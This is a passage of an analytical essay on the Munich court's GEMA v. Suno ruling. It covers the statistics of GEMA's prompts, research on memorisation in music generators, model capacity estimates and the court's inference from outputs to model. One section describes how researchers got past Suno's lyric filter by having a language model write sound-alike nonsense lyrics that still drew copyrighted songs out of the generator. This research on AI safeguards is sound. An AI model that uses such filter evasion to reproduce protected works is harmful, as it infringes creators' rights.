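It is also unclear why the testers entered 176 prompts for one song and four for another. They may have stopped as soon as they had a usable result, or kept going in the hope of a better one. Perhaps several people tried "Atemlos" independently because it was the best-known German song on the list. These explanations would lead to very different estimates of how easily the model reproduces the song.

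Even if exactly one of the 176 prompts had succeeded, the underlying rate would remain uncertain. With a true rate of 1 in 176, the earlier formula for repeated attempts puts the chance of at least one success at

$$1-\left(\frac{175}{176}\right)^{176} \approx 0.63$$

So 176 prompts would produce at least one success about 63% of the time. One success in 176 attempts gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 32.

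The same formula shows what the smaller counts can add:

| True success rate per prompt | At least one success in 4 prompts | In 14 prompts | In 176 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 68% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 20 | 19% | 51% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 176 | 2.3% | 7.7% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 1.4% | 16% |

A success within four prompts would be surprising if the generator reproduced "Mambo No. 5" only once in 176 attempts, so the count, taken alone, suggests that this chorus comes up fairly often. The count for "Atemlos" is compatible with almost any frequency, from hardly ever to most of the recordings.

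The other 3,441 prompts make even the "Mambo No. 5" result less certain. If GEMA had tried 50 songs four times each, and the generator reproduced every one of them at a rate of 1 in 176, then on average about one of the 50 would have produced a success within its four prompts. If GEMA then sued over that song, one success in four prompts would make it look far easier to reproduce than it was. Nothing in the judgment indicates that this happened, but nobody can rule it out without knowing how GEMA selected the songs.

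These uncertainties matter much more for estimating how often the songs appear than for judging whether the model memorised them. The best match among 352 recordings is a poor guide to what a typical user will hear, but it can be good evidence that the model retained the song if it is long and distinctive.

### Whether the tests reflected ordinary use

Suno also objected more broadly to how GEMA had used the generator. It pointed out that the generator produces no output without a prompt, and said that GEMA had supplied as much information about the originals as it could. Suno argued that entering complete original lyrics was neither common nor the intended use, and that its terms of use forbade it. It concluded that GEMA had set out to produce infringements and was solely responsible for the results. *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, a summary of the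 ruling by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as an argument that GEMA had deliberately narrowed its prompts.

GEMA replied that users enter original lyrics all the time, and cited forum posts and social media. The court agreed that this was well-known behaviour. Its examples in paragraph 382 include two YouTube tutorials, one a step-by-step guide to making AI covers with Suno and the other promising to "Turn Famous Songs into Cash". The court also cited a Reddit post from February 2025 by a user astonished that Suno had started to show an error message when they entered original lyrics. The post is good evidence that entering them had worked before, and it suggests that Suno was blocking at least some lyrics by then, so it may not have been possible to repeat GEMA's tests later.

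These examples show that some people used Suno this way, but not how many. They also differ from GEMA's tests, in which GEMA always chose a style that matched the original. Someone making a cover may want "Atemlos" as heavy metal or "Rasputin" as a lullaby, and the six outputs don't show whether the original melody survives such a change. The tests also provide no evidence of how often users who write their own lyrics might get somebody else's tune by accident.

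An ordinary user could have run these tests. GEMA's press release stresses that its prompts were "simple", which is true of their wording, though entering one of them 176 times takes persistence. If each recording counts as one song, the four prompts for "Mambo No. 5" fit within one day's free allowance of 10 songs. The 176 prompts for "Atemlos" would take a free user more than five weeks, but a subscriber paying $10 could enter them all within a month and have 148 songs left over.

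The generator can also reproduce a song for users who each try a prompt only once, if enough people try. Suno had 2.21 million visitors in October 2024. If one visitor in 1,000 had entered the "Atemlos" prompt once, and the generator had reproduced the song in only 1 of 176 attempts, about 13 of them would have received it that month. The court reasoned similarly when it held that the outputs reached a public. With so many visitors, it was enough, in the court's view, if only every fourth or every 176th attempt produced something substantially similar to the original.

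Whether the tests were typical matters more for Suno's responsibility than for memorisation. If a model can produce the chorus of "Forever Young" from its lyrics, the information needed to do so came from somewhere, regardless of who wrote the prompt. The court accordingly held that a breach of Suno's terms of use was irrelevant to whether the model had memorised the songs. It used the tutorials and forum posts to support its view that Suno knew what its generator could be used for.

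According to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *KI und Urheberrechte*, a report from the news agency dpa on the day of the ruling, Suno said that the court had relied on a false account of how Suno's technology works and how people use it. Suno could have provided better evidence than anyone else of how people use its service. It was able to analyse thousands of GEMA's prompts and could presumably have done the same for a sample of its other users, to find out how many of them enter the lyrics of well-known songs, but the court cited no such figures.

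## What other tests show about memorisation in music generators

All six recordings in GEMA's case came from GEMA's own tests, so independent experiments on Suno's generator are a useful check. In paragraph 244, LG München I cited one from the paper *Bob's Confetti*, which it said showed that Suno's model is *besonders anfällig* (particularly susceptible) to memorisation. The experiment is good evidence that Suno's generator can produce music very close to famous songs, but very weak evidence that other generators are less prone to this.

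The paper first appeared in July 2025. The numbers below come from an early 2026 revision and may differ from those the court saw.

### How "Bob's Confetti" tested Suno

By the time of the experiment, Suno's website rejected prompts that contained well-known English lyrics. The researchers tested whether this kind of filter prevents copying, or whether words that only sound like the lyrics are enough to make the model reproduce the song. They used a language model to rewrite famous lyrics as nonsense while keeping the rhymes, syllables and stresses roughly the same. The results read like misheard lyrics, and the paper takes its title from one of them, a substitute for a phrase in Eminem's "Lose Yourself".

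The team tested Suno's generator and YuE, an open song generator, but mostly with different prompts:

- **Sound-alike lyrics on Suno:** 11 rap, pop and K-pop songs, with three outputs each, plus two Christmas songs.
- **Original lyrics on YuE:** six songs in English and several in Mandarin and Cantonese.
- **Original lyrics on Suno:** two Cantonese songs, because the filter did not catch them.

They also tried the lyrics on Google's video generator Veo 3, which produced scenes resembling the original music videos. The experiment included none of GEMA's six songs, and the paper does not say which version of Suno's model the team used.

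Most of the scores came from AudioJudge, a program built on an OpenAI audio model. It rates how similar two recordings are, from 0 to 1, in melody, rhythm, harmony, vocal identity and style. The researchers added two measures from a toolkit called MiRA. CLAP compares the general character of the sound, and CoverID comes from research on recognising cover versions. Because the paper is inconsistent about how to read CoverID, its argument rests mainly on AudioJudge. In the tables, a low CoverID score means a closer match, but the text describes the score as a measure of overlap with training data, which would make a high score the closer match.

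To check AudioJudge, the researchers had it compare outputs with the wrong originals. These mismatched pairs scored 12 to 30 out of 100, while outputs paired with the right song scored 65 to 92. This is reassuring, but both the words and the music sounded alike in the matching pairs, so AudioJudge may have given some credit for the words. A stricter check would have been to compare each original with a new tune sung to the same lyrics.

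### What the numbers show

The paper reports an average similarity of 91% for sound-alike lyrics on Suno. Two control conditions scored much lower:

| Lyrics in the prompt | Melody | Rhythm | Harmony | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Same meaning, different sound | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Same sound, different meaning | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

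The control groups were small, with six outputs for random words and eight for paraphrases. The paper describes the 91% as an average across all songs, but its own results for the 11 main songs are lower:

| Song | How closely the new lyrics sounded like the old | Melody | Rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Gentleman" (PSY) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| "Humble" (Kendrick Lamar) | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| "Gangnam Style" (PSY) | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
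| "APT" (Rosé and Bruno Mars) | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| "Can't Help Falling in Love" (Elvis Presley) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| "DNA" (Kendrick Lamar) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| "Dope" (BTS) | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| "We Will Rock You" (Queen) | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| "Lose Yourself" (Eminem) | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| "Let It Be" (The Beatles) | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| "Espresso" (Sabrina Carpenter) | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
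| **Average of the 11 songs** | | **0.74** | **0.79** |

With harmony included, the average is about 0.76, which is still far above the result for random words but below 0.91. The 0.91 figure probably comes from a selection of the outputs, though the paper does not specify which.

The results also fall into two groups. Seven songs scored at least 0.80 for melody, and the other four scored no higher than the paraphrases' average of 0.60. The paraphrases were written to have different syllable counts, so their melody scores are surprisingly high. Perhaps their meaning was enough to make the generator reproduce part of the song, or AudioJudge tends to score melody too high. In either case, a score of 0.60 is weak evidence that the generator copied a tune.

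For GEMA's purposes, the Elvis song is probably the most informative of the seven. Its rewritten lyrics differed from the original in meaning, the researchers gave no genre, and the song has a distinctive sung melody. The two Kendrick Lamar tracks are rap, so a high melody score is weaker evidence that the generator reproduced a composed tune. In three of the four K-pop songs, the new lyrics sounded almost exactly like the old ones, which gave the generator a strong cue to the original.

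A model may have memorised a song even if its output gets a low score. "Let It Be" scored only 0.45 on Suno with sound-alike lyrics, but 0.95 on YuE with the original lyrics. The difference could come from the model or the prompt. Testing the original lyrics on Suno would have helped to show which, but the filter blocked them.

The original-lyrics tests are closer to what GEMA did. On YuE, five of the six English songs scored between 0.85 and 0.95 for melody, and "Lose Yourself" scored 0.40. The two Cantonese songs on Suno scored 0.99 and 0.90. When YuE was given the lyrics of one Mandarin ballad with four style settings, from no style to upbeat electronic pop, the melody score stayed between 0.90 and 0.95. GEMA always chose a style that suited the original, and this result suggests that the choice may not have mattered much, at least if Suno's model behaves like YuE.

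The human ratings in this part of the study also cover only YuE's outputs, not Suno's. Fifteen people heard pairs of originals and outputs and rated their musical similarity from 1 to 5, with instructions to ignore the words. When the prompt contained the original lyrics, the median rating was about 2.9 for English songs and 3.7 for Mandarin ones. With paraphrased lyrics, the medians were about 1.6 to 1.8. Listeners therefore heard clearly more similarity when the original lyrics were used, but they rated a typical English output as only moderately similar to its original.

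### How far the study supports the court

The court wrote that when a user enters text resembling a song's lyrics, Suno's model is especially good at generating music very close to the original. This is a fair description of what the model can do for seven of the 11 songs, but it is too strong for the other four.

The evidence comparing Suno with other models is weaker. The researchers did not try sound-alike lyrics on any other song generator, so those results cannot show that Suno's model is worse. They wrote that Suno had "an even stronger tendency to replicate training data" than YuE, but this is based on the two Cantonese songs, and only one of them, by the rock band Beyond, was tested on both generators. It scored 0.99 for melody on Suno and 0.95 on YuE, with different style descriptions, which is not enough evidence to rank the two models.

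The German word *besonders* does not have to imply a comparison. The court may only have meant that the model is very susceptible, which is easier to defend. The court also relied on the paper's mix of automatic scores and human ratings, but the human ratings did not cover Suno.

The experiment has two other important gaps. The researchers did not have Suno's training data, so they had to assume that it contained the songs. Suno admits this for all six songs in GEMA's case. They also did not test lyrics from songs outside the training data, which would have shown how often a match arises without memorisation. The random lyrics cannot show this because they do not fit the original tune.

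The study makes GEMA's results more believable. People with no stake in the lawsuit typed words into the same company's generator and got back recognisable songs, even when the words were only approximately right. Exact lyrics would probably work at least as well. But the study cannot establish anything about "Rasputin" or "Atemlos", and the court used it only as background to its own comparison of the songs.

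### Other experiments on music and audio models

In October 2026, *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* reported a check of a music model that takes a recording as its prompt instead of text. The developers keep a list of the training recordings that should have influenced each output, and the check looked for copying from recordings not on that list. It rarely found any, so not every music model constantly reproduces its training data.

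However, the paper is of limited use to Suno because the model tested does not accept lyrics and, according to the paper, a different catalogue would need its own check. The counts are also minimums, because the researchers listened only to cases that their search software had flagged and left out bass and drum parts.

*Ghost in the Encoder*, from September 2026, is more relevant because it examines the internals of a model that generates songs from lyrics. The researchers gave the open model ACE-Step 1.5 the lyrics of 2,000 popular songs, 20 by each of 100 artists, with the artists' names removed. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the artist from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt.

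| Where the classifier looked | Correct artist |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 1.0% |
| Word counts in the lyrics | 8.5% |
| The model's representation of the words before processing | 15.3% |
| Output of the part that processes lyrics | 34.4% |
| The link from there to the part that generates sound | 29.2% |
| The finished audio | 10.9% |
| The original recordings, for comparison | 44.9% |

The model has evidently learned to extract much more about an artist from the lyrics than word counts show, and some of this information reaches the part that makes the sound. This is a plausible way for lyrics alone to lead a generator to a particular artist's music.

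The final step is less certain. The finished audio contains the sung lyrics, so the classifier may have picked up on the words or their rhythm rather than an imitation of the artist's music. The classifier also had to recognise an artist across different songs, which is a different task from finding a stored melody. Since the developers have not documented the 1.8 million songs they trained on, the researchers could only assume that most of the 2,000 were among them.

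*Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (2025) describes a method that steers a diffusion model away from memorised content during generation, without retraining it. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* reports that this kind of guidance reduces copying in an open text-to-audio model. The model's parameters stay the same, so less copying in the outputs does not mean that the model has lost the content.

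Earlier work mainly showed that audio models can memorise at all. MusicGen's developers found that the 2023 model could reproduce exact or nearly exact fragments when they prompted it with training recordings. In 2024, Epple and colleagues put inaudible watermarks into training music and detected them in a model's outputs. This is strong evidence that something from particular recordings survives training, because nobody would expect a model to produce the watermarks by chance. *Bob's Confetti*, which summarises both results, notes that researchers had done little large-scale work on models that take lyrics.

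Developers rarely test for memorisation, perhaps partly because the usual quality measures do not reveal it. *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* points out that a model that simply copied its training songs could score perfectly on these measures.

### The outputs in the US record companies' case

Universal, Sony and Warner also tried to get Suno's generator to reproduce famous songs before they sued in June 2024. Their complaint compared generated songs with the originals. In the best-known example, the testers entered lyrics from Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode" and a description of 1950s rock and roll. The method is much the same as GEMA's and has the same weakness, because the companies chose which outputs to present.

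In the American case, by contrast, the outputs were useful mainly as evidence that Suno had trained on the companies' music, which it had not disclosed at the time. The companies own recordings, and US copyright in a recording does not stop anyone from making a new one that imitates its sound. A generated version of "Johnny B. Goode" can therefore be very similar to the original recording without infringing that copyright.

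In its August 2024 answer, Suno said that its training data presumably included recordings owned by the companies, and it defended the training as fair use. As in Munich, the outputs are therefore no longer needed as evidence that Suno used this kind of music. But the Munich court also considered whether the model still contained the songs, while the American dispute has centred on whether Suno was allowed to copy the recordings for training.

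The case originally concerned 560 recordings. On 18 September 2026, Universal and Sony companies filed a second suit over 60,202 more, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026), a report from a website that tracks AI copyright cases. The judge had said that these recordings belonged in a parallel case instead of an amended version of the first. The companies also argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train its newer v6 models on unlicensed music, according to Campbell's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (2026).

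Suno answered the labels' second suit on 20 October. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that the company again admitted taking training audio from YouTube with the download program yt-dlp. Suno relies on fair use and on copyright misuse, a defence against owners who try to extend their rights beyond what copyright gives them.

Ten days later, Suno asked the court to pause the second suit until it decides in the first whether the training was fair use. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) describes the expected decision as a summary judgment, which a US judge can give without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. As of the end of October 2026, the American court had not ruled on fair use. Even if Suno won completely, the ruling would not settle whether its model memorised "Johnny B. Goode".

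### What makes memorisation more likely

Memorisation is usually explained by repetition. In paragraph 246, the court wrote that researchers suspect memorisation happens mainly in large models and especially when the same item appears many times in the training data. The court's source, a 2024 study by Yang and colleagues, examined models that write computer code, so for music this remains a suspicion.

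There is a simple reason to expect the same effect in music. Training tries to reduce a model's average error over all its examples. If song $s$ appears $k_s$ times and the model's error on it is $\ell_s$, the average is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_s k_s\,\ell_s$$

where $N$ is the total number of recordings. A song with 40 identical copies counts 40 times as much as a song with one. The model therefore gains more from learning that song in detail, and training also adjusts its parameters to fit the song more often.

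Training data can repeat a composition even if the recordings are not identical. YouTube may have an official video of "Daddy Cool", a remastered version, several television performances and many covers. The voices and instruments differ, but the words and tune stay largely the same. If Suno collected many of these, the model would have been trained repeatedly on these words set to this tune, while the details of any one recording would have mattered less. This could explain how a generator might reproduce a melody well without copying a particular recording. The hypothesis is reasonable, but none of the experiments described here tested it.

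Suno's own account of its technology is close to this explanation. Suno told the court that several versions of a work in the training data strengthen the statistical connection between metadata and musical properties such as key and rhythm. It said that if a user then enters metadata that is rare in the training data as a whole, the outputs will mostly have similar properties. Suno did not accept that this amounts to memorising a song, but it does describe repetition as making a song's features easier to reproduce, and lyrics are among the rarest metadata a user can enter.

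Repetition may help a model to retain a song, but the prompt also has to lead the model to it. A request for "70s disco" fits thousands of songs, and *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* notes that outputs from such descriptions tend towards the average of everything that fits. The full lyrics of "Rasputin" fit essentially one composition, much as the name in the Stable Diffusion experiment fitted one photo. A generator could therefore have memorised a song yet almost never reproduce it from ordinary style descriptions.

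There is little direct evidence on what causes memorisation in audio models. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* cites a 2024 experiment by Bralios and colleagues in which audio diffusion models memorised more as the training set got smaller. This fits the formula, because each recording makes up a larger share of a small dataset. The result suggests that a model trained on millions of songs would memorise relatively little of each on average, but it could still memorise more of a few famous songs that appear in dozens of versions.

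*Bob's Confetti* is also inconclusive. Across its 11 songs, the closeness of the rewritten lyrics to the originals was a poor predictor of how closely the music matched. The correlations were between 0.24 and 0.40, and none was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the difference may lie in how densely the training data covered each song, but they could not check this.

The two Christmas songs show how hard it is to judge the repetition theory from outside. "Jingle Bells" must be among the most frequently recorded tunes in the world, so under that theory it should score higher than the less widely recorded "Jingle Bell Rock". Yet its melody scores were between 0.70 and 0.80, while "Jingle Bell Rock" reached 0.95. The prompts may explain the difference, because the new words for "Jingle Bells" were much further from the original in sound, with a similarity of 0.59 against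 0.93 for "Jingle Bell Rock".

Almost all the songs in these lyric-based tests are hits, as are GEMA's six. If the generator reproduces many of them, fame and repetition may be the reason, but checking this would require also testing obscure songs from the same training data. If the generator reproduced an obscure song just as easily, that would be strong evidence against this explanation.

A proper experiment would use newly written songs, so that no other version could be in the training data. Researchers would add some songs once, some 10 times and some 100 times, train the model, and then enter the lyrics. A second set, with different cover versions instead of identical copies, would show whether repeating the composition is enough for the model to memorise it. This would be expensive at Suno's scale but possible with a smaller model. Suno could first count how many versions of "Atemlos"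 and the other five songs were in its training data, which would cost much less.

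## How the court reasoned from the outputs to the model

Nobody examined the parameters of Suno's model in court. The judges concluded that v3.5 and v4 contain the six songs by reasoning backwards from the six recordings GEMA had filed. Paragraphs 242 to 261 of the judgment set out the argument, which has five premises:

1. Suno trained the model on the six songs.
2. The songs are clearly recognisable in the outputs.
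3. GEMA's prompts were simple and open-ended, so they did not dictate the music.
4. The outputs are too long, too complex and too similar to the songs for the match to be a coincidence.
5. Suno offered no plausible explanation other than memorisation.

Both sides accept that the songs were in the training data, and the judges decided by ear that the songs were recognisable in the outputs. The court still had to rule out other sources for the music. A week before the ruling, the forensic musicologist McBrearty (2026) argued in *Germany Is About to Rule on AI Music* that GEMA's test was circular for the lyrics, which GEMA had typed in, but could work for the tune, because nobody had given that to the generator.

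### The standard of proof

Section 286 of the German Code of Civil Procedure lets judges decide by free conviction whether a factual claim is true, based on everything they have heard and read in the case. Under long-standing case law of the Federal Court of Justice, they must be certain enough for practical life, but they need not rule out all doubt. This standard is stricter than the "more likely than not" standard of American civil cases, but it doesn't require scientific proof.

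GEMA had asked for two procedural shortcuts. One was prima facie evidence (*Anscheinsbeweis*), which applies when general experience points to a typical cause. The other was a duty on Suno to explain how the outputs arose, since only Suno could look inside its system. Suno replied that no such general experience existed and that it had already explained its technology in full. The judges did not expressly rely on either shortcut and said they were convinced. But they counted Suno's lack of a plausible explanation against it, which came close to imposing the duty GEMA had asked for.

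The same judges had used this method in the case against OpenAI. According to the first headnote of that judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), comparing a work with the output of a simple prompt can be enough to convince a court that the model memorised the work. The OpenAI appeal may therefore decide whether the method is acceptable in the Suno case too.

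Suno also argued that EU law forbids reasoning from a later reproduction back to the system that produced it, citing a 2011 decision of the EU Court of Justice about fragments of broadcasts in the memory of satellite decoders. LG München I answered in paragraph 274 that the decision concerns when to assess whether fragments amount to a copy, not what an output can prove. This seems right, because whether a model has retained a tune is a question of fact, and courts routinely infer facts they cannot observe.

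### Whether the lyrics dictate the music

Suno argued that a lyric's syllable count, stresses and punctuation dictate its rhythm and where its melody rises and falls. If so, GEMA had supplied much of the music by typing in the lyrics. GEMA replied that lyrics determine only which syllables are stressed.

The court largely agreed with GEMA. It accepted that a tune has to fit its words, for instance by placing stressed syllables on strong beats, but found that this leaves most musical decisions open:

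| Element | What the prompt may influence | What it leaves open, according to the court |
|---|---|---|
| Melody | how the notes are matched to the syllables | pitches, direction, intervals, motifs, repetition |
| Rhythm | the length of some notes and their place in the bar | time signature, syncopation, rhythmic motifs |
| Tempo | the style and mood usually set it | the lyrics do not require any particular speed |
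| Harmony | at most a cultural association with major or minor | key, chord progression, modulation |

The court is clearly right about melody. Schubert and Heinrich Werner set Goethe's poem "Heidenröslein" to quite different tunes, and many Germans can sing both.

Suno's argument also conflicts with the rest of its defence. It told the court that repeating a prompt does not reliably produce the same result, and that its generator is meant to produce creative variety. If the lyrics of "Atemlos" dictated their melody, every recording made from them should have had that melody. The sound-alike lyrics in *Bob's Confetti* are further evidence against Suno's argument. They kept roughly the original syllables and stresses, but the melody was not a close match for four of the 11 songs.

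The court's position is weaker for tempo and beat. It wrote that style usually sets the tempo, and GEMA had specified the style. A request for "Disco, late 70s" makes a steady dance beat likely whether or not the model has memorised "Rasputin". Tempo and key can also come from the lyrics, as in the open model studied in *Ghost in the Encoder*, which has a component that chooses both from the lyrics alone. A match in tempo, beat or key should therefore be treated as weak evidence of memorisation, and a match in melody as much stronger evidence.

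According to the published judgment, GEMA's style labels named only genres, decades and male voices, and its testers repeated each prompt unchanged. These facts answer an objection, good in principle, that McBrearty (2026) raised in *The GEMA v Suno Verdict dropped today. So many questions*, after the ruling but before the full text was public. McBrearty argued that a tester can push a generator towards a tune without naming a note, for example by asking for a melody that stays within an octave and favours open intervals, and that with enough attempts even a slight push might be enough.

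Lyrics can still identify a melody for someone who already knows it, even though they don't determine it. People who know "Daddy Cool" will probably hear the melody in their heads when they read the words, but nobody could work it out from the words without having heard the song. Suno attributed any similarities partly to prompts that narrowed the generator's "search space". That is a fair description of what lyrics do, but the melody must already be in that space, because the prompt did not supply it.

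### Coincidence and musical convention

In paragraph 258, the court ruled out chance as the reason the outputs reproduced the lyrics (*Liedtexte*). This must be a slip, because GEMA had entered the lyrics itself. The wording resembles the OpenAI ruling, in which, according to PwC's summary, the court excluded chance because the lyrics were long and complex. In the Suno case, that reasoning has to apply to the music. The court referred to the length and complexity of the generated pieces and their extensive similarity to the training data, but it did not estimate how likely an accidental match was. Suno had not argued that the matches were accidental.

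Musical convention is a more serious alternative explanation than chance. A model might produce something close to a simple pop tune because it has learned how such tunes usually go. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues call this kind of learning generalisation in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), and argue that generating a text does not necessarily prove memorisation, since a model that has learned to add can correctly answer a sum it has never seen.

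They also showed how this can mislead researchers. They trained language models on increasing amounts of text without duplicates, then prompted them with the first 32 tokens of 64-token passages. Models trained on very little text could complete every training passage. Models trained on enough text completed training passages almost exactly as often as unseen ones, so their successes were due to generalisation. Without the unseen passages for comparison, a researcher could have mistaken all of these completions for memorisation. Famous songs are a different case because they appear in many versions, but GEMA's tests lacked the same comparison.

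How much convention can explain depends on how predictable the tune is. Suppose that a chorus has 30 notes, and that the words and style leave only two options at each of the 29 steps from one note to the next. An output counts as a match if at most three steps are wrong. For a model that has never encountered the song, the chances would be:

| How the tune moves | One output matches | At least one of 352 outputs matches |
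|---|---|---|
| Both options are equally likely at every step | 1 in 131,000 | 0.3% |
| The model picks the conventional option 80% of the time, and the tune always follows it | 14% | almost 100% |
| The model picks the conventional option 80% of the time, but the tune departs from it at 14 steps | 1 in 5.6 million | 0.006% |

The numbers are invented, and real melodies have more than two options, but the example shows that length alone is not enough to establish memorisation. A model could reproduce a completely predictable chorus without having memorised it, but would practically never do so for an equally long chorus with enough surprises.

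McBrearty makes the same point about the actual songs, which he describes as fairly simple and often covered. In his view, similar outputs prove memorisation only if the shared material could not have come from common musical vocabulary. But in GEMA's published transcriptions of "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and "Big in Japan", he found the outputs closer to the originals than shared vocabulary and style could comfortably explain. Much of the material was ordinary, but it came in the same order and on the same words.

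He also noticed that the outputs sometimes replaced an original chord with a more conventional one. For instance, the chorus of "Daddy Cool" has C minor where the output has C7. He suspects that this is evidence against memorisation. But partial memorisation could also explain it, since a model that had retained the tune but not every chord would probably fill the gaps with common ones.

### What a single output can prove

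GEMA filed only one output per song. The court considered this enough because the core of the model is deterministic and randomness is introduced only afterwards (paragraph 259). A model can therefore have memorised a song even if it produces something different on the next attempt.

That conclusion is correct, but determinism is no evidence that the model contains a song, because a model trained without "Forever Young" would be just as deterministic. Softmax also gives every token a probability above zero, so any transformer could in theory produce any sequence of tokens, given enough attempts. The strength of the evidence from an output depends on how much more likely that output is if the model memorised the song than if it did not.

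Bayes' theorem expresses this as

$$\frac{P(M \mid E)}{P(\text{not } M \mid E)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(E \mid M)}{P(E \mid \text{not } M)}$$

where $M$ means that the model memorised the song and $E$ is the evidence. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence. Because GEMA picked the best output, $E$ is the fact that at least one of $n$ outputs matched. If a single output matches with probability $q$ when the model has memorised the song and with probability $r$ when it has not, the ratio is

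$$\frac{1-(1-q)^n}{1-(1-r)^n}$$

With roughly 352 recordings for "Atemlos" and an assumed $q$ of 1 in 176, the evidence is about 2,500 times as likely with memorisation as without it if an accidental match has a probability of one in a million. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, the evidence is only about three times as likely. Selecting the best output therefore weakens the proof only slightly when the match is long and distinctive, but it can make a match of conventional material almost worthless as evidence. Selection matters much less for "Mambo No. 5", because GEMA's testers tried it only four times.

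The court accepted in paragraph 279 that the probability and repeatability of an output could be relevant to whether a model has memorised a work. This is hard to reconcile with its decision that one output per song was enough, since it could have asked how many of the other outputs matched.

GEMA selected the songs as well as the outputs. McBrearty found nine pairs of transcriptions on GEMA's website, including three Modern Talking songs that are not part of the lawsuit: "Cheri Cheri Lady", "Brother Louie" and "You're My Heart, You're My Soul". He suspects that these did not meet GEMA's standard in some way, although GEMA evidently considered them similar enough to publish. The reason may instead be legal. Dieter Bohlen wrote all three songs, and GEMA might have left them out if it had no extra agreement with him.

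### Whether the model has room for the songs

Suno told the court that its parameters could not mathematically hold even 1% of the training data. The court called this irrelevant because GEMA, whose case concerned six songs, had never claimed that the model stored all of the data. With one million training songs, a limit of 1% would leave room for 10,000 of them, and even 0.1% would leave room for 1,000.

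Suno's figure may well be correct, depending on what counts as storing a song. Researchers usually estimate a model's capacity by training small models on random data, which contain no patterns to learn, and measuring how many bits the models retain per parameter. Morris and colleagues found about 3.6 bits. An earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li, based on invented biographies, was about 2 bits, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two into a range of 2 to 4. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a lower figure of about 0.8 bits, and *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports between 0.5 and 1.

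The size of Suno's model does not seem to be public, so the following table assumes one billion parameters. It counts a recording as about 31 million bits, the size of a four-minute MP3 file, and a composition as 3,500 bits, based on 500 notes with 7 bits per note for pitch and duration together.

| Estimate | Bits per parameter | Recordings that would fit | Tunes that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
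| *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, lower end | 0.5 | 16 | 143,000 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 26 | 224,000 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 65 | 571,000 |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 117 | 1.03 million |

If storing a song means storing its recording, Suno's limit of 1% is higher than the estimates allow, because even the highest would leave room for only about 0.01% of one million recordings. But GEMA sued over compositions, which take up much less space. Six tunes of this size need only 21,000 bits, or 0.004% of the lowest capacity in the table.

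These comparisons are rough. The models in Morris and colleagues' capacity experiments had at most 20 million parameters and handled tokens with no musical meaning. A music generator also needs most of its capacity for voices, instruments and languages, and it would not store a tune as a list of notes. Still, the gap between 21,000 bits and several hundred million bits is so large that capacity cannot be a serious obstacle to retaining six tunes.

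The same research supports a better version of Suno's argument. Morris and colleagues found that once the training data exceed a model's capacity, the model retains less about individual examples and relies more on general patterns. Suno's model trained on millions of songs, so it has probably retained very little that is specific to the average one. But it may have trained on many versions of a famous song and so retained more of it. Repetition made a large difference in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, where models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times but only 1 bit after 100 times.

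The estimates may also be too low. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that earlier researchers often trained their models too briefly and tuned them too little. In their own experiments, with up to 49,920 random facts, the width a one-layer transformer needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. This result does not translate directly into a number of songs, partly because they counted the table of token vectors separately, and that table grew with the number of facts. But if they are right, Suno's capacity argument is even weaker.

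### Suno's own explanation

Suno's alternative to memorisation was that its model had learned statistical patterns, which the prompts had called up. It explained this most specifically in a written submission of 13 February 2026, which stated that entering rare metadata leads to outputs with similar musical properties.

In paragraph 246, the court included this statement in its discussion of what causes memorisation, though it did not call it an admission. Suno's wording is more limited than an admission, because Suno mentioned key, rhythm and other properties without expressly including melody, and many songs share a key and a rhythm.

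However, there is no obvious reason why the mechanism Suno described would be limited to key and rhythm. Nearly every recording with the words of "Atemlos" also has its tune. If the model learns which music usually accompanies those words, it learns a pattern from a single composition. Suno's distinction between general patterns and the content of a song makes sense for a genre label, but it largely disappears for a complete lyric.

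The court was therefore slightly too harsh in saying that Suno had described no plausible alternative. Suno had an explanation, but for prompts like GEMA's it describes something very close to what the court meant by memorisation.

### The refused technical expert

Suno asked the court to appoint a technical expert to determine whether the six songs, or parts of them, were stored or memorised in the model. In paragraph 261, the court refused for several reasons:

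- Whether parameters amount to a copy is a legal question, which an expert cannot answer.
- Suno wanted to prove that its model does not work like a large database, but the court had not assumed that it does. Nor had it assumed that an output is an exact copy of a training example.
- Suno claimed that outputs cannot prove memorisation, but it had not dealt sufficiently with the studies GEMA filed, and its own technical report contained no facts that pointed to another explanation.

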